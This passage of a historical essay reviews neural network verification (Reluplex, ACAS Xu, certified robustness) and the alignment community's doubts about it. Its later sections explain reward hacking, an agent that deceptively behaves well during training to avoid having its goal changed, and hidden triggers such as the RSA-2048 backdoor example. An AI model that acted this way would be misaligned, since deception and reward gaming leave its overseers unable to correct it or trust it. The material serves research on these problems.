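The networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table that mapped sensor readings to manoeuvres. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

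Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

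One property that Reluplex proved is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast towards the drone, which is also flying fast. The exact version defines each of these conditions numerically. "Almost straight ahead", for example, means within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. The proofs for all 42 networks to which the property applied took just under eight hours in total and needed only 52,080 splits, although each network has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on-off patterns.

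Katz and colleagues tried ten such properties, with mixed results.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and closing | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved for the one network tried |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
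| Intruder distant and much slower | Never give "clear of conflict" the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tried |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tried |

This was a big advance on earlier tools. The networks that Armando Tacchella had verified, and discussed with MIRI in 2014, had at most 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight easier problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each. The best of the five solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight and took at most 93 seconds on any of them.

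This was possible in aviation partly because people had already decided what the system should do. The inputs were a few physical quantities with units, the outputs were five advisories, and the old table gave a reference answer for many situations. Engineers also had a reason to want proof. They had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and no number of simulations can rule out a mistake between the points tested.

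Even here, the specification was sometimes wrong. When Reluplex found that 35 networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score even though the intruder was distant and slow, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and the property had not allowed for that. In the counterexample after "weak left", however, the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Reluplex could find both conflicts, but a person who knew the system had to decide whether to change the network or the requirement.

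None of the ten properties states that the aircraft won't collide. Proving that requires a model of how aircraft move when they follow the system's advice. André Platzer, another of MIRI's interviewees, had worked with colleagues on a proof of this kind for a table-based version of the system. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods.

Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, and verifiers can now handle much larger ones. The annual competition has included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though these problems allow only small changes to the input. Researchers also still build on the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. Proofs of this kind are still far from possible for large language models.

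### What formal methods would need for AI in general

Few AI systems have a table of correct answers to be checked against. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what would have to change before formal methods could handle AI systems more broadly. They wrote the first version in July 2016, after a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University, and took most of their examples from self-driving cars.

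A verifier in their account needs three things: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and a property (Φ). It then determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. In the ACAS Xu work, S was the network itself, E was little more than a range for each of five numbers, and Φ was a condition on five scores. Seshia and colleagues saw trouble with all three in other AI systems, and listed five challenges:

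- Engineers must model an environment that they understand only partly.
- They must write a specification for tasks that nobody knows how to define.
- They must model a system that has a great many learned parameters and may go on learning after its release.
- They need faster algorithms that can generate realistic test data and give numerical answers as well as yes or no.
- They would like to design systems that are correct from the start, so that verification doesn't come only at the end.

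Reluplex was a faster verification algorithm. It also needed no simplified model of the network, provided that the network was no longer learning. It did not address the environment or the specification, because work in aviation had already dealt with both.

The usual way to model an uncertain environment is to assume it can do anything that certain constraints permit, including things that would never happen. A system that is safe under this assumption is also safe in reality. This works well for a computer chip with a clearly defined interface, but for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. And if the model lets other drivers do almost anything, the verifier will report many crashes that no real driver would cause.

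Seshia and colleagues proposed that engineers work backwards to find the assumptions about the surroundings under which the car is safe, and that the car check while driving that those assumptions still hold. They had managed to extract such assumptions only in simple cases. They also wanted to learn models of human drivers from data, for example with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

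Alignment researchers were interested in the same technique for a different purpose. Seshia and colleagues wanted to predict a driver well enough to prove something about the car, while alignment researchers wanted a system to learn what a person wants and then help bring it about. An error in the learned goals would undermine the guarantee about the car, but it would give the alignment researchers' system the wrong aim.

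Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible to write a specification for some learned components, such as the part of a car that tells people from other objects. "When the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem," they wrote. They suggested specifying how the whole car should behave instead. For instance, a specification can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving, without defining what a person looks like.

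This is a good answer for cars, though an incomplete one, because the car measures its distance from objects with its own sensors and may fail to detect some of them. The approach also depends on having a physical condition that covers most of what people fear, as avoiding collisions does for cars, wherever the passengers are going. A system that writes software or gives advice can do harm in ways that no single physical condition covers, and specifying the whole of such a system is at least as hard as specifying its parts.

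Seshia and colleagues also noted that formal methods researchers usually state requirements that are either true or false, while machine learning researchers state them as a reward or cost function to optimise. They recommended specifications that measure how well a system satisfies a requirement. Such specifications can still leave something out, which was alignment researchers' worry about rewards, though the recommendation might have given the two groups a common topic.

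### Five problems with a cleaning robot

The list that appeared in June 2016 took Steinhardt's earlier advice to MIRI about how to present the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for machine learning researchers and said that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively. By an accident they meant harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

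- *Negative side effects.* The robot might break things that its reward doesn't mention. A penalty for any change to the room sounds like a remedy, but it would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing the room as well.
- *Reward hacking.* A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess could switch off its camera. If it earned reward for using cleaning supplies, it could pour bleach down the drain.
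- *Scalable oversight.* Nobody has time to inspect the office for hours after every training run. The robot has to learn from cheap signals, such as whether the user looks happy, and only occasionally from a careful evaluation.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens.
- *Distributional shift.* A robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap.

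The first three arise because the objective is wrong or impractical to evaluate often. A verifier is of limited use for these because it needs a correct Φ to start with. For the other two, Amodei and colleagues assumed that the designers have the right objective but the system learns from too little data or the wrong data. These two were closer to existing work on verification, some of which the paper discusses, including methods that let a robot explore only where a known safe policy can still return it to safety. The paper also recommends building learning systems that satisfy a definite "contract", the term Steinhardt used in 2015 for a checkable requirement.

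Still, the paper mainly called for experiments. To study side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggested a toy world in which an agent moves a block past some vases without being told to protect them. To study oversight, they suggested giving an agent its reward in only 10 per cent of its attempts and seeing whether it learned nearly as fast. A machine learning student could start on either with familiar tools. Proving a theorem about the agent would have required a different background, and would not obviously have helped.

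Amodei and colleagues discussed formal verification directly in two places. They thought verifying parts of a system could prevent some kinds of reward hacking, such as an agent exploiting a software bug to overwrite its own reward. They added that it might be possible to build a very reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the system in check, much as Luke Muehlhauser had hoped.

In the other passage, part of a review of related efforts, they praised the "impressive and successful effort" to verify the federal aircraft collision-avoidance system, citing Platzer and colleagues. But they added that this research had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

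That was a fair description in June 2016. Eight months later, Katz and colleagues verified neural networks from the same family of aircraft systems, so the remark's timing looks unlucky. But I doubt their result would have changed the authors' minds.

 The agents they had in mind used much larger networks, and nobody had a table of correct behaviour for an office robot.

In *Security and Alignment*, a blog post from this period, Christiano argued that computer security and AI alignment had a great deal in common. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he thought that if a serious failure could arise naturally in an advanced AI, an attacker would probably engineer it first. He therefore wanted researchers in the two fields to understand each other's goals better.

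But Christiano made an exception for formal verification, which he said "does not seem directly relevant to alignment". He accepted that it helps people build secure systems, and that engineers could use it to design components that definitely satisfy some contract. Working out which contract to satisfy seemed relevant to him, but he was less excited about getting better at proving that a system satisfies a given one.

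On this view, even an infinitely fast verifier would not solve the main problem. The ACAS Xu results fit this argument quite well, since the proofs were valuable because the contract already existed. The best reply is probably Steinhardt's from 2015, that more people would try to write contracts for complex situations if they had better tools. The ACAS Xu networks' bias towards their previous advisory slightly supports this reply, because the researchers learned that their requirement was wrong by trying to prove that the networks met it.

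### Certified robustness as common ground

In 2018 the two fields came close to sharing a technique. Researchers kept proposing defences against tiny changes to a picture that make a network give the wrong answer, and others kept finding attacks that beat those defences. A proof that no attack within a given limit can succeed would end the contest for attacks within that limit.

Reluplex could already supply such proofs, but slowly. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points, and the hardest proof took about four hours. Two groups now used a faster method that may fail to prove a true property, and trained the network so that it would usually succeed. One group was Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford, and the other was Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon.

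Wong and Kolter's method replaces each ReLU with a looser condition that has straight edges. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The looser condition requires only that the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most

u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the whole ReLU curve between l and u. Any bound that holds for the triangle also holds for the real unit, so the method is sound.

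The earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows what this gains. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The second ReLU leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged. Adding them gives

y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is at most 2.5 when both inputs are at most 1. Intervals gave 3 and the true maximum is 2, so the triangle is still loose, but it is just tight enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 without any split.

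Wong and Kolter trained networks to reduce an upper bound on the worst error that any allowed change to the input could cause. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did much the same for networks with one hidden layer, but used a semidefinite programming relaxation to compute the bound.

Both groups reported results on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a network and proved that no such attack could raise its test error above 35 per cent. Wong and Kolter proved a limit of 5.8 per cent for a convolutional network. Both figures are upper limits, so some pictures counted as errors may be safe from every attack.

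Steinhardt had now co-written both a list of alignment problems and one of the first certified defences. The two subjects were also related. Amodei and colleagues had warned that if a neural network computes the reward, an agent might find inputs that fool the network into giving a high score, and they suggested borrowing defences against adversarial examples. But they said such defences could address only some forms of reward hacking.

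The cleaning robot shows why the subset is small. When the robot covers its camera, the picture goes black and most pixels change by far more than 0.1, so the certificate doesn't apply. Even a perfectly robust classifier wouldn't help, because it would correctly report no visible mess in a black picture. The mistake is rewarding the robot for what it sees. Moving from a factory to an office also changes the picture by much more than any limit for which researchers could prove robustness.

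Certified robustness also avoided the specification problem. A person had already labelled each digit, and everyone agrees that a 7 is still a 7 after a barely visible change. The label and the limit on the change together make a complete specification, which researchers can generate automatically for thousands of pictures. This gave verification researchers plenty of properties on which to compare their tools. It was much less useful to alignment researchers, who were looking for a way to specify behaviour in situations that nobody had labelled.

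A certificate could still protect a learned reward from small, deliberate distortions. For it to do more, researchers would have to define a small change to a situation, such as the state of an office, as clearly as they can define a small change to a picture.

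## Doubts about proving anything about goals or deception, 2018–2022

At least one leading alignment researcher was following neural network verification closely by early 2018. Paul Christiano, who had earlier seen little direct use for formal verification in alignment, published an essay that February on how to keep AI systems from failing catastrophically. He discussed verification as one of three approaches, citing Reluplex, which was a year old, and the certified defence that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had just published. Ignorance is therefore not a good explanation for why alignment researchers left the subject alone.

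They had reasons for their doubts, and some of them also had reasons to want proofs. Seven arguments from these years are worth testing separately, because faster verifiers would weaken only some of them.

### Christiano's three approaches to the worst case

Training improves a system's average performance, but Christiano worried that a powerful system could do well a million times and then do something irreversible. He thought this was one of the most likely reasons alignment might turn out to be impossible with existing kinds of machine learning.

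He did not demand a system that never makes mistakes. He distinguished benign failures, in which the system is merely incompetent, from malign ones, in which it applies its intelligence to something harmful, and he mainly wanted to rule out the malign ones. That requires a test of what counts as unacceptable. Christiano gave the job to an "overseer", which might be a person with a lot of AI help, and which should be smarter than the system it judges. Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, quoted his two conditions for the test in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Roughly, they are:

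- If a system always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
- Requiring a system to always behave acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder.

This test allows honest mistakes and useless behaviour, so a cleaning robot that stands still all day passes. Because ordinary training has to make the robot useful, the test only has to exclude disasters, which is a much narrower task than fully defining good behaviour.

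Christiano's three approaches were:

- *Adversarial training.* An adversary searches for inputs that make the system behave unacceptably, and developers train the system on whatever the adversary finds.
- *Verification.* Developers look for a proof that no such input exists.
- *Transparency.* Developers look inside the network to work out when it would misbehave.

Adversarial training can miss rare failures because they are hard to find. Christiano imagined that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, while failures that nobody had found would keep occurring in the real world.

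Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, tried the approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Its researchers trained a filter to reject text in which somebody gets injured, and people, some using a software tool, searched for injuries it would miss. After the researchers trained the filter on these examples, people needed about twice as long to find a new one. They could still find new examples, however, which a proof would have ruled out.

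### Argument 1: nobody can write the specification

A verifier needs a property to prove, and nobody has a formula for "never does anything catastrophic". Christiano thought that the size of the networks was a serious problem but not clearly a hopeless one. Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, and it might satisfy an undemanding property with room to spare. The missing specification looked to him more like a deal-breaker, and he sketched three ways around it:

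1. *Use a judge as the specification.* Developers could build a slow, careful model of the overseer and prove that a fast network never does anything the slow model would reject. Slowness is tolerable because nobody has to run the judge once the fast network is in use.
2. *Build up trust in stages.* If people trust a weak model, many copies of it working together could judge a slightly stronger one. Verification would then extend the trust from each model to the next.
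3. *Do without a written specification.* Some proofs give an imaginary attacker more freedom than any real attacker has. Wong and Kolter's triangle, for example, allows a unit to produce outputs that a real ReLU never produces. If even this attacker cannot cause a failure, no real input can. Christiano suggested extending the overseer's judgement to such impossible cases.

He didn't think any of these was satisfactory on its own. One reader objected that verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, whereas consulting a human-based overseer takes a lot of resources. The reader guessed that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano was not sure this was true in general. He replied that verification might not add much to the resources required if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn.

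If the judge is a neural network that scores outputs for harmfulness, then "the score never exceeds the limit" is an ordinary input-output property of two networks joined together. Existing verifiers could check it if both networks were small. But the proof would still be correct if the judge mistakenly gave a harmful output a low score. People would have to trust the judge as they had to trust the formula before, which is close to the objection Luke Muehlhauser raised in 2013.

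The argument is therefore a strong objection to proving general safety, but a weak one to proving narrower properties that people can write down, such as those proved for the aircraft networks.

### Argument 2: a proof about outputs can miss a deceptive system

Even if developers had a definition of acceptable outputs for the situations they knew about, deceptive alignment would still be a problem. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive to deceive with an agent that crosses a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. Developers can modify the agent only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A twice, they leave it alone and it can go to B on the remaining three runs.

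This works only if the agent's goal extends beyond the current run, the agent has some model of what training rewards, and the agent expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

The argument against verification goes like this:

1. During training and testing, a deceptive system gives the same outputs as one that has the intended goal.
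2. An input-output property mentions only inputs and outputs, so it cannot express which goal a system has.
3. The deceptive system misbehaves when it meets a trigger, meaning some sign that nobody will modify it any more.
4. Verifiers can handle large networks only in small regions around known examples, and the trigger may lie far outside those regions.
5. To cover the trigger as well, somebody would have to define acceptable outputs for every situation the system could meet.

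A very small network shows how a trigger can escape a proof. Let x and t each lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = x + 100 × ReLU(t − 0.99).

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. When t is at most 0.99, the ReLU outputs zero, so y equals x and the property holds. A proof for all t between 0.4 and 0.6 would be correct, but it would not cover t = 1, where y can reach 2.

A language model has far more possible inputs that could act as triggers. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470. Suppose a verifier proved that a model behaves acceptably on one of these prompts and on every prompt that differs from it in at most three tokens. The proof would cover about 2 × 10^19 prompts, or about one in 4 × 10^450. Even if the proof allowed changes to any 50 of the 100 tokens, it would cover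 only about one prompt in 10^206.

These numbers make it impossible to test every prompt, but they don't rule out a proof. Reluplex proved properties of the aircraft networks over whole continuous ranges of inputs. In the small example above, a verifier that lets t take any value from 0 to 1 finds the failure immediately. Verification is therefore confined to small regions (step 4) because of the network's size and the verifier's speed, and a powerful enough verifier would not have this limit.

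Some triggers would defeat any verifier that people could realistically build. Christiano's example is a system that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had publicly factored. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary or verifier searching for such an input would have to factor the number first. If the region X included such inputs, a sound verifier would never certify the system as safe, but would run out of time and report "unknown".

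Step 5 holds for any verifier, because no amount of computing power would supply the missing definition of acceptable outputs. Step 2 does too, since an input-output property cannot express a goal whichever verifier is used. But as with the agent in the maze, the goal matters only because people have to leave some inputs out or can't fully define which outputs are harmful.

Some alignment researchers also took Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can check for deception directly. The theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary computer program, including one that runs forever with unlimited memory, has a given kind of behaviour. It does not apply to a single network that reads 100 tokens and stops, because in principle somebody could try all 10^470 prompts. That would take absurdly long, but clever proof methods can sometimes reduce the computation needed.

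### Argument 3: nobody can recognise a goal inside a network

If proofs about outputs can miss a bad goal, one could instead try to prove something about the network's inner workings. Hubinger and colleagues considered a training process that proves properties of the systems it produces and uses those proofs to choose among them. They called such methods desirable but out of reach, mainly because tools for understanding the inside of a network were so limited. They also worried that the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. Developers might need another training process to produce one that good, and could then face the same problem again.

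Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, aimed to get some of the benefit of a proof without needing one. The adversary only has to describe an input that would cause bad behaviour, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. The overseer then looks inside the network and estimates how likely the system is to misbehave in that situation.

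Christiano wanted to restrict the descriptions. "An input that contains X" would be allowed, but "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone" would not, because no system could pass such a test. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger used probabilities in place of this restriction. For a description α, the system's penalty is

P(α is true of an input in real use) × P(the system behaves unacceptably, given α).

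If α has a 1 per cent chance of coming true and the overseer estimates a 50 per cent chance of misbehaviour if it does, the penalty is 0.5 per cent. The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty, and the model is trained to reduce that penalty. Far-fetched descriptions carry small penalties because they are unlikely to come true.

The overseer should start out very uncertain and stay that way unless the network is transparent enough to reduce that uncertainty. A sound verifier is similar in that it does not treat "unknown" as a pass. Hubinger suggested that the adversary could be trained only as a theorem prover, since such narrow training data might give it little chance to become deceptive itself.

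Most of the difficulty lies in enabling the overseer to interpret the network. Hubinger thought the most critical requirement was for developers to be able to find a system that performs well, behaves acceptably and is transparent enough to show this to the overseer. He knew of no method that could ensure they would find one.

He also thought preventing deception would be easier than detecting it. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to deceive its trainers to gain a later opportunity. It would have to start caring about more than that task before it could become deceptive, so overseers could watch for that change while the system still had no motive to hide anything.

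This third argument rests on what people could do in 2019, so better tools for interpreting networks would weaken it. Some researchers have since adopted a weaker goal. ARC (the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded) plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate has to hold up even when the model is, in effect, working against it, but ARC doesn't have to prove that the model will never cause a catastrophe.

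### Argument 4: some failures are too dangerous to test for

The case in favour of verification starts from the weakness of testing. Hubinger calculated how much a clean record is worth when a system fails at random. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably m times, its future uses will be just like its past ones, and people begin by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is then

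n/(m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable results, the chance of an unacceptable one is about 1 per cent over the next 10,000 uses and about 50 per cent over the next million. The risk would be higher with a deceptive system, because it would look for differences between testing and real use.

Such odds can be tolerable when no single mistake does much harm, since developers can keep correcting the system as people use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, relies on this when it suggests that its training method might be sufficient where a few mistakes are acceptable, and that more is needed where they aren't.

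Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, at the Mila institute in Montreal, were interested in mistakes that nobody could correct. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction, the third of which was formal verification for machine learning. They pointed out that nobody wants to answer the question "will this system overthrow human society after it is deployed?" by experiment. They argued that engineers test the parts of a bridge or a rocket but also use physics to work out in advance what the whole structure can bear, and that writing the argument down shows which assumptions would lead to a collapse if they were false.

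Critch and Krueger made modest use of the verification literature in their agenda on existential risk. They cited Reluplex and several other papers on verifying neural networks to show that researchers could start right away. They also cited work on verified compilers by Ramana Kumar, who had won one of the 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute. Critch and Krueger did not rank verification above the other 28 directions, and they expected the specifications for society-wide safety to come partly from those directions, such as research on how people think and what they believe.

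Critch and Krueger also saw a risk that developers who know every property to be verified will fix exactly those problems and overlook the rest. They recommended withholding some specifications from developers when the stakes are very high, just as machine learning researchers keep back some of their data for a final test.

They argue convincingly that testing is not enough, but they don't show that proof is available. Bridge engineers have an established theory that connects loads to collapses, but nobody has a comparable theory that connects a network's weights to its effects on society.

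### Argument 5: designers can prove that a kind of agent is beneficial

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, hoped to avoid the specification problem by changing what the proof is about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was also the first author of the research priorities behind the 2015 open letter. He had little faith in provably enforceable restrictions on a superintelligent machine's behaviour, which he compared to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He wanted to design machines according to three principles:

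1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those values are.
3. The machine learns about them by observing the choices that people make.

Russell and his collaborators turned these principles into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. The researchers could then prove things about a robot that plays the game well.

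To illustrate their result about off-switches, suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5.

- If the robot simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- If the robot switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If the robot waits and lets the person decide, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

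The robot does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, because the person has information that the robot lacks. It no longer has this reason to wait if it becomes certain of the action's value. The reason also depends on the person's judgement. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth 0.2, and the robot would do better to act, which is worth 0.4.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell also reported that, under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, people are on average never worse off with the robot than without it. He added that the robot will tend to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know.

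These proofs don't require anybody to write down human values, which makes them a serious reply to the argument about specifications. But they are theorems about an idealised agent, whereas verification researchers prove things about actual networks. Russell's theorems apply to a network only if it plays the game as described, and training it to play the game would not guarantee this. The network might learn to act like an uncertain, helpful robot during training while having some other goal, and proving otherwise would again require recognising a goal inside a network.

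### Argument 6: proof tools would change little in practice

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty asked whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should become experts in formal verification tools. The year before, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours had suggested that this might be a promising career. Dougherty enjoyed working with proof assistants, programs that help people write and check proofs, but ended up pessimistic about the career.

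Dougherty distinguished three possible futures:

| Case | What happens | Use for proof tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formally specifiable safety | People write down what safe AI is, and find a version that a computer can work with | Yes |
| Informally specifiable safety | People write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no usable computer version exists | Little or none |
| Nonspecifiable safety | People never write it down | None for safety as a whole |

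Dougherty thought it between two thirds and three quarters likely that AI safety doesn't give an expert in proof tools a way to make a difference. One reason was that disaster might come from the accumulated effects of the average behaviour of many systems that aren't trying to do what people intend. In that case, removing rare errors from each system may not prevent it.

The other reason for doubt was that companies might adopt a method before anyone had formally specified it. Dougherty imagined a future in which researchers solve the main alignment problems in 2035 with a new training method, and companies sell products based on it within a few years. A complete formal specification of the method appears only in 2043, when careless versions of it are already running much of the economy. Dougherty also quoted Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who admitted in 1995 that the world had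 not suffered much from the kind of problem his field set out to solve.

Dougherty also looked for a role for proof experts in Russell's programme and didn't find one. In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches a theorem that a machine's behaviour will, with very high probability, be close to the best possible for people. Somebody would still have to decide what probability is high enough, and Dougherty would have liked a guarantee without such a threshold.

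Readers were, if anything, more sceptical. One wrote that nobody seemed to expect the formally specifiable case to occur in practice. Another, who had worked on machine learning for formal verification before moving to alignment, thought that most people in effective altruism who would be good at verification could do more good by working on alignment directly. That is a plausible reason for talented people to leave verification for alignment without bringing verification methods with them.

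The estimate was one person's judgement, and Dougherty invited readers to reach a different one. It mainly concerned proof assistants for software, and only indirectly programs such as Reluplex. Dougherty thought improving verification for machine learning might make sense in case regulators one day demand certified AI, if one already believed such certificates would be pivotal.

### Argument 7: engineers can verify parts of a system and properties of its internal states

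Even someone who doubts that an AI's goals can be verified can accept proofs about components. Dougherty gave the example of a smart city, where engineers can prove, without defining a good city, that the traffic lights will never all be green at once. Similarly, a bank can verify that its password check leaks no information and leave the rest of its website unverified.

Such a proof is more useful when the harm has to pass through the verified part. If an AI system can reach the outside world only through a small program that controls its access to files and networks, a proof about that program can establish limits on what the system can do, whatever its goals are. The proof doesn't prevent the system from sending harmful advice through a permitted channel to a person who follows it.

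The other reply to the deception argument is that a specification can refer to a network's internal states if somebody has worked out what they represent. In the small network with the hidden trigger, the harmful behaviour depends entirely on one unit, ReLU(t − 0.99). Anyone who knows this can use a verifier to check whether that unit ever switches on, without listing the harmful outputs.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger suggested something similar for large systems. Developers might build a network with separate parts for its model of the world, its planning and its goal. The overseer could then inspect the goal directly, and would only have to check that the other parts favour no particular set of values.

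A verifier might help with a more modest version. Suppose researchers find an internal value h that represents whether the system is in training or in real use. Write f(x, h) for the network's output when its input is x and somebody sets that value to h. The property

f(x, h) = f(x, h′) for every allowed x, h and h′

means that the system does not use this value to decide how to behave. It is a precise specification, and it mentions neither human values nor a catalogue of catastrophes. A verifier could check it by comparing two copies of the network.

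The hard part is finding h, because nobody labels the units of a trained network, and the same information may be spread over many of them or stored in several places. If the network contained a second record of whether it was in training, the system could act on that record even though the proof about h was correct. Researchers would therefore need some assurance that they had found every copy, which was well beyond the transparency tools of 2019. Work that combines proofs with an understanding of a network's internals began to appear only in 2024.

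## Citations, jobs and grants before 2023

The arguments of 2018–2022 don't show how much contact the two communities had, because someone who doubts that a proof can show what an AI system is trying to do may still cite verification papers, hire the people who write them or fund their work. The two communities seem to have cited each other rarely, though nobody has measured this well. Some money and a few people moved between them, mostly through certified robustness, and the people who moved often stopped working on proofs.

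### Maps of the literature

Several groups have mapped AI safety research by collecting papers and sorting them into clusters. None set out to measure the links between verification and alignment, so their maps give only indirect evidence.

The most useful map of research papers groups them by their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "corrigibility". They then read titles and abstracts to discard clusters on other subjects, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Toner and Acharya described a ninth cluster, on AI risk, separately, and five of the nine are relevant here.

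| Cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 |
| Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback | 1,352 |
| AI risk and the future of AI | 1,268 |

On Toner and Acharya's map, testing and verification has its own cluster, well away from learning from human feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is in the AI risk cluster, where only Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* has more citations. These positions suggest that the fields were separate, but closely related work can also land in different clusters. For example, the map puts testing and verification apart from the main cluster on adversarial examples, even though certified robustness was developed as a defense against them. Toner and Acharya don't report how many citations run between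 the clusters, and their search may have missed other clusters of verification papers because their keywords did not include "verification".

The overlap between the two fields also depends on which texts count as AI safety. Control theorists and verification researchers are part of the field if it is defined by peer-reviewed papers, but nearly absent if it is defined by the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, sorted 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 preprints by their wording into five clusters, none of them about verification. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) starts from peer-reviewed papers instead, and one of its four clusters is about controlling agents safely under constraints in uncertain environments, which is exactly what control theorists and verification researchers work on.

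In *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, Shah recommended a database of papers from 2016 to 2020 to anyone who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in technical AI safety. The database covers safety-motivated papers from organisations that focus on safety, so it excludes most university verification groups almost by definition. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a large increase in research since 2015 and named value alignment as the most important long-term topic, but this growth is weak evidence about contact between specialities.

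Joint papers would be better evidence than citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, arguing that a joint paper shows people working on a problem together, while a citation is a noisy sign of whether anyone took in the work. The study excludes everyone with only one paper in its dataset, which leaves 4,564 authors, about 22 per cent of the total. No comparable study of verification and alignment seems to exist. That filter would be a bad idea in such a study, because a verification researcher's single paper on alignment is exactly the kind of link it should look for.

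### Two reference lists

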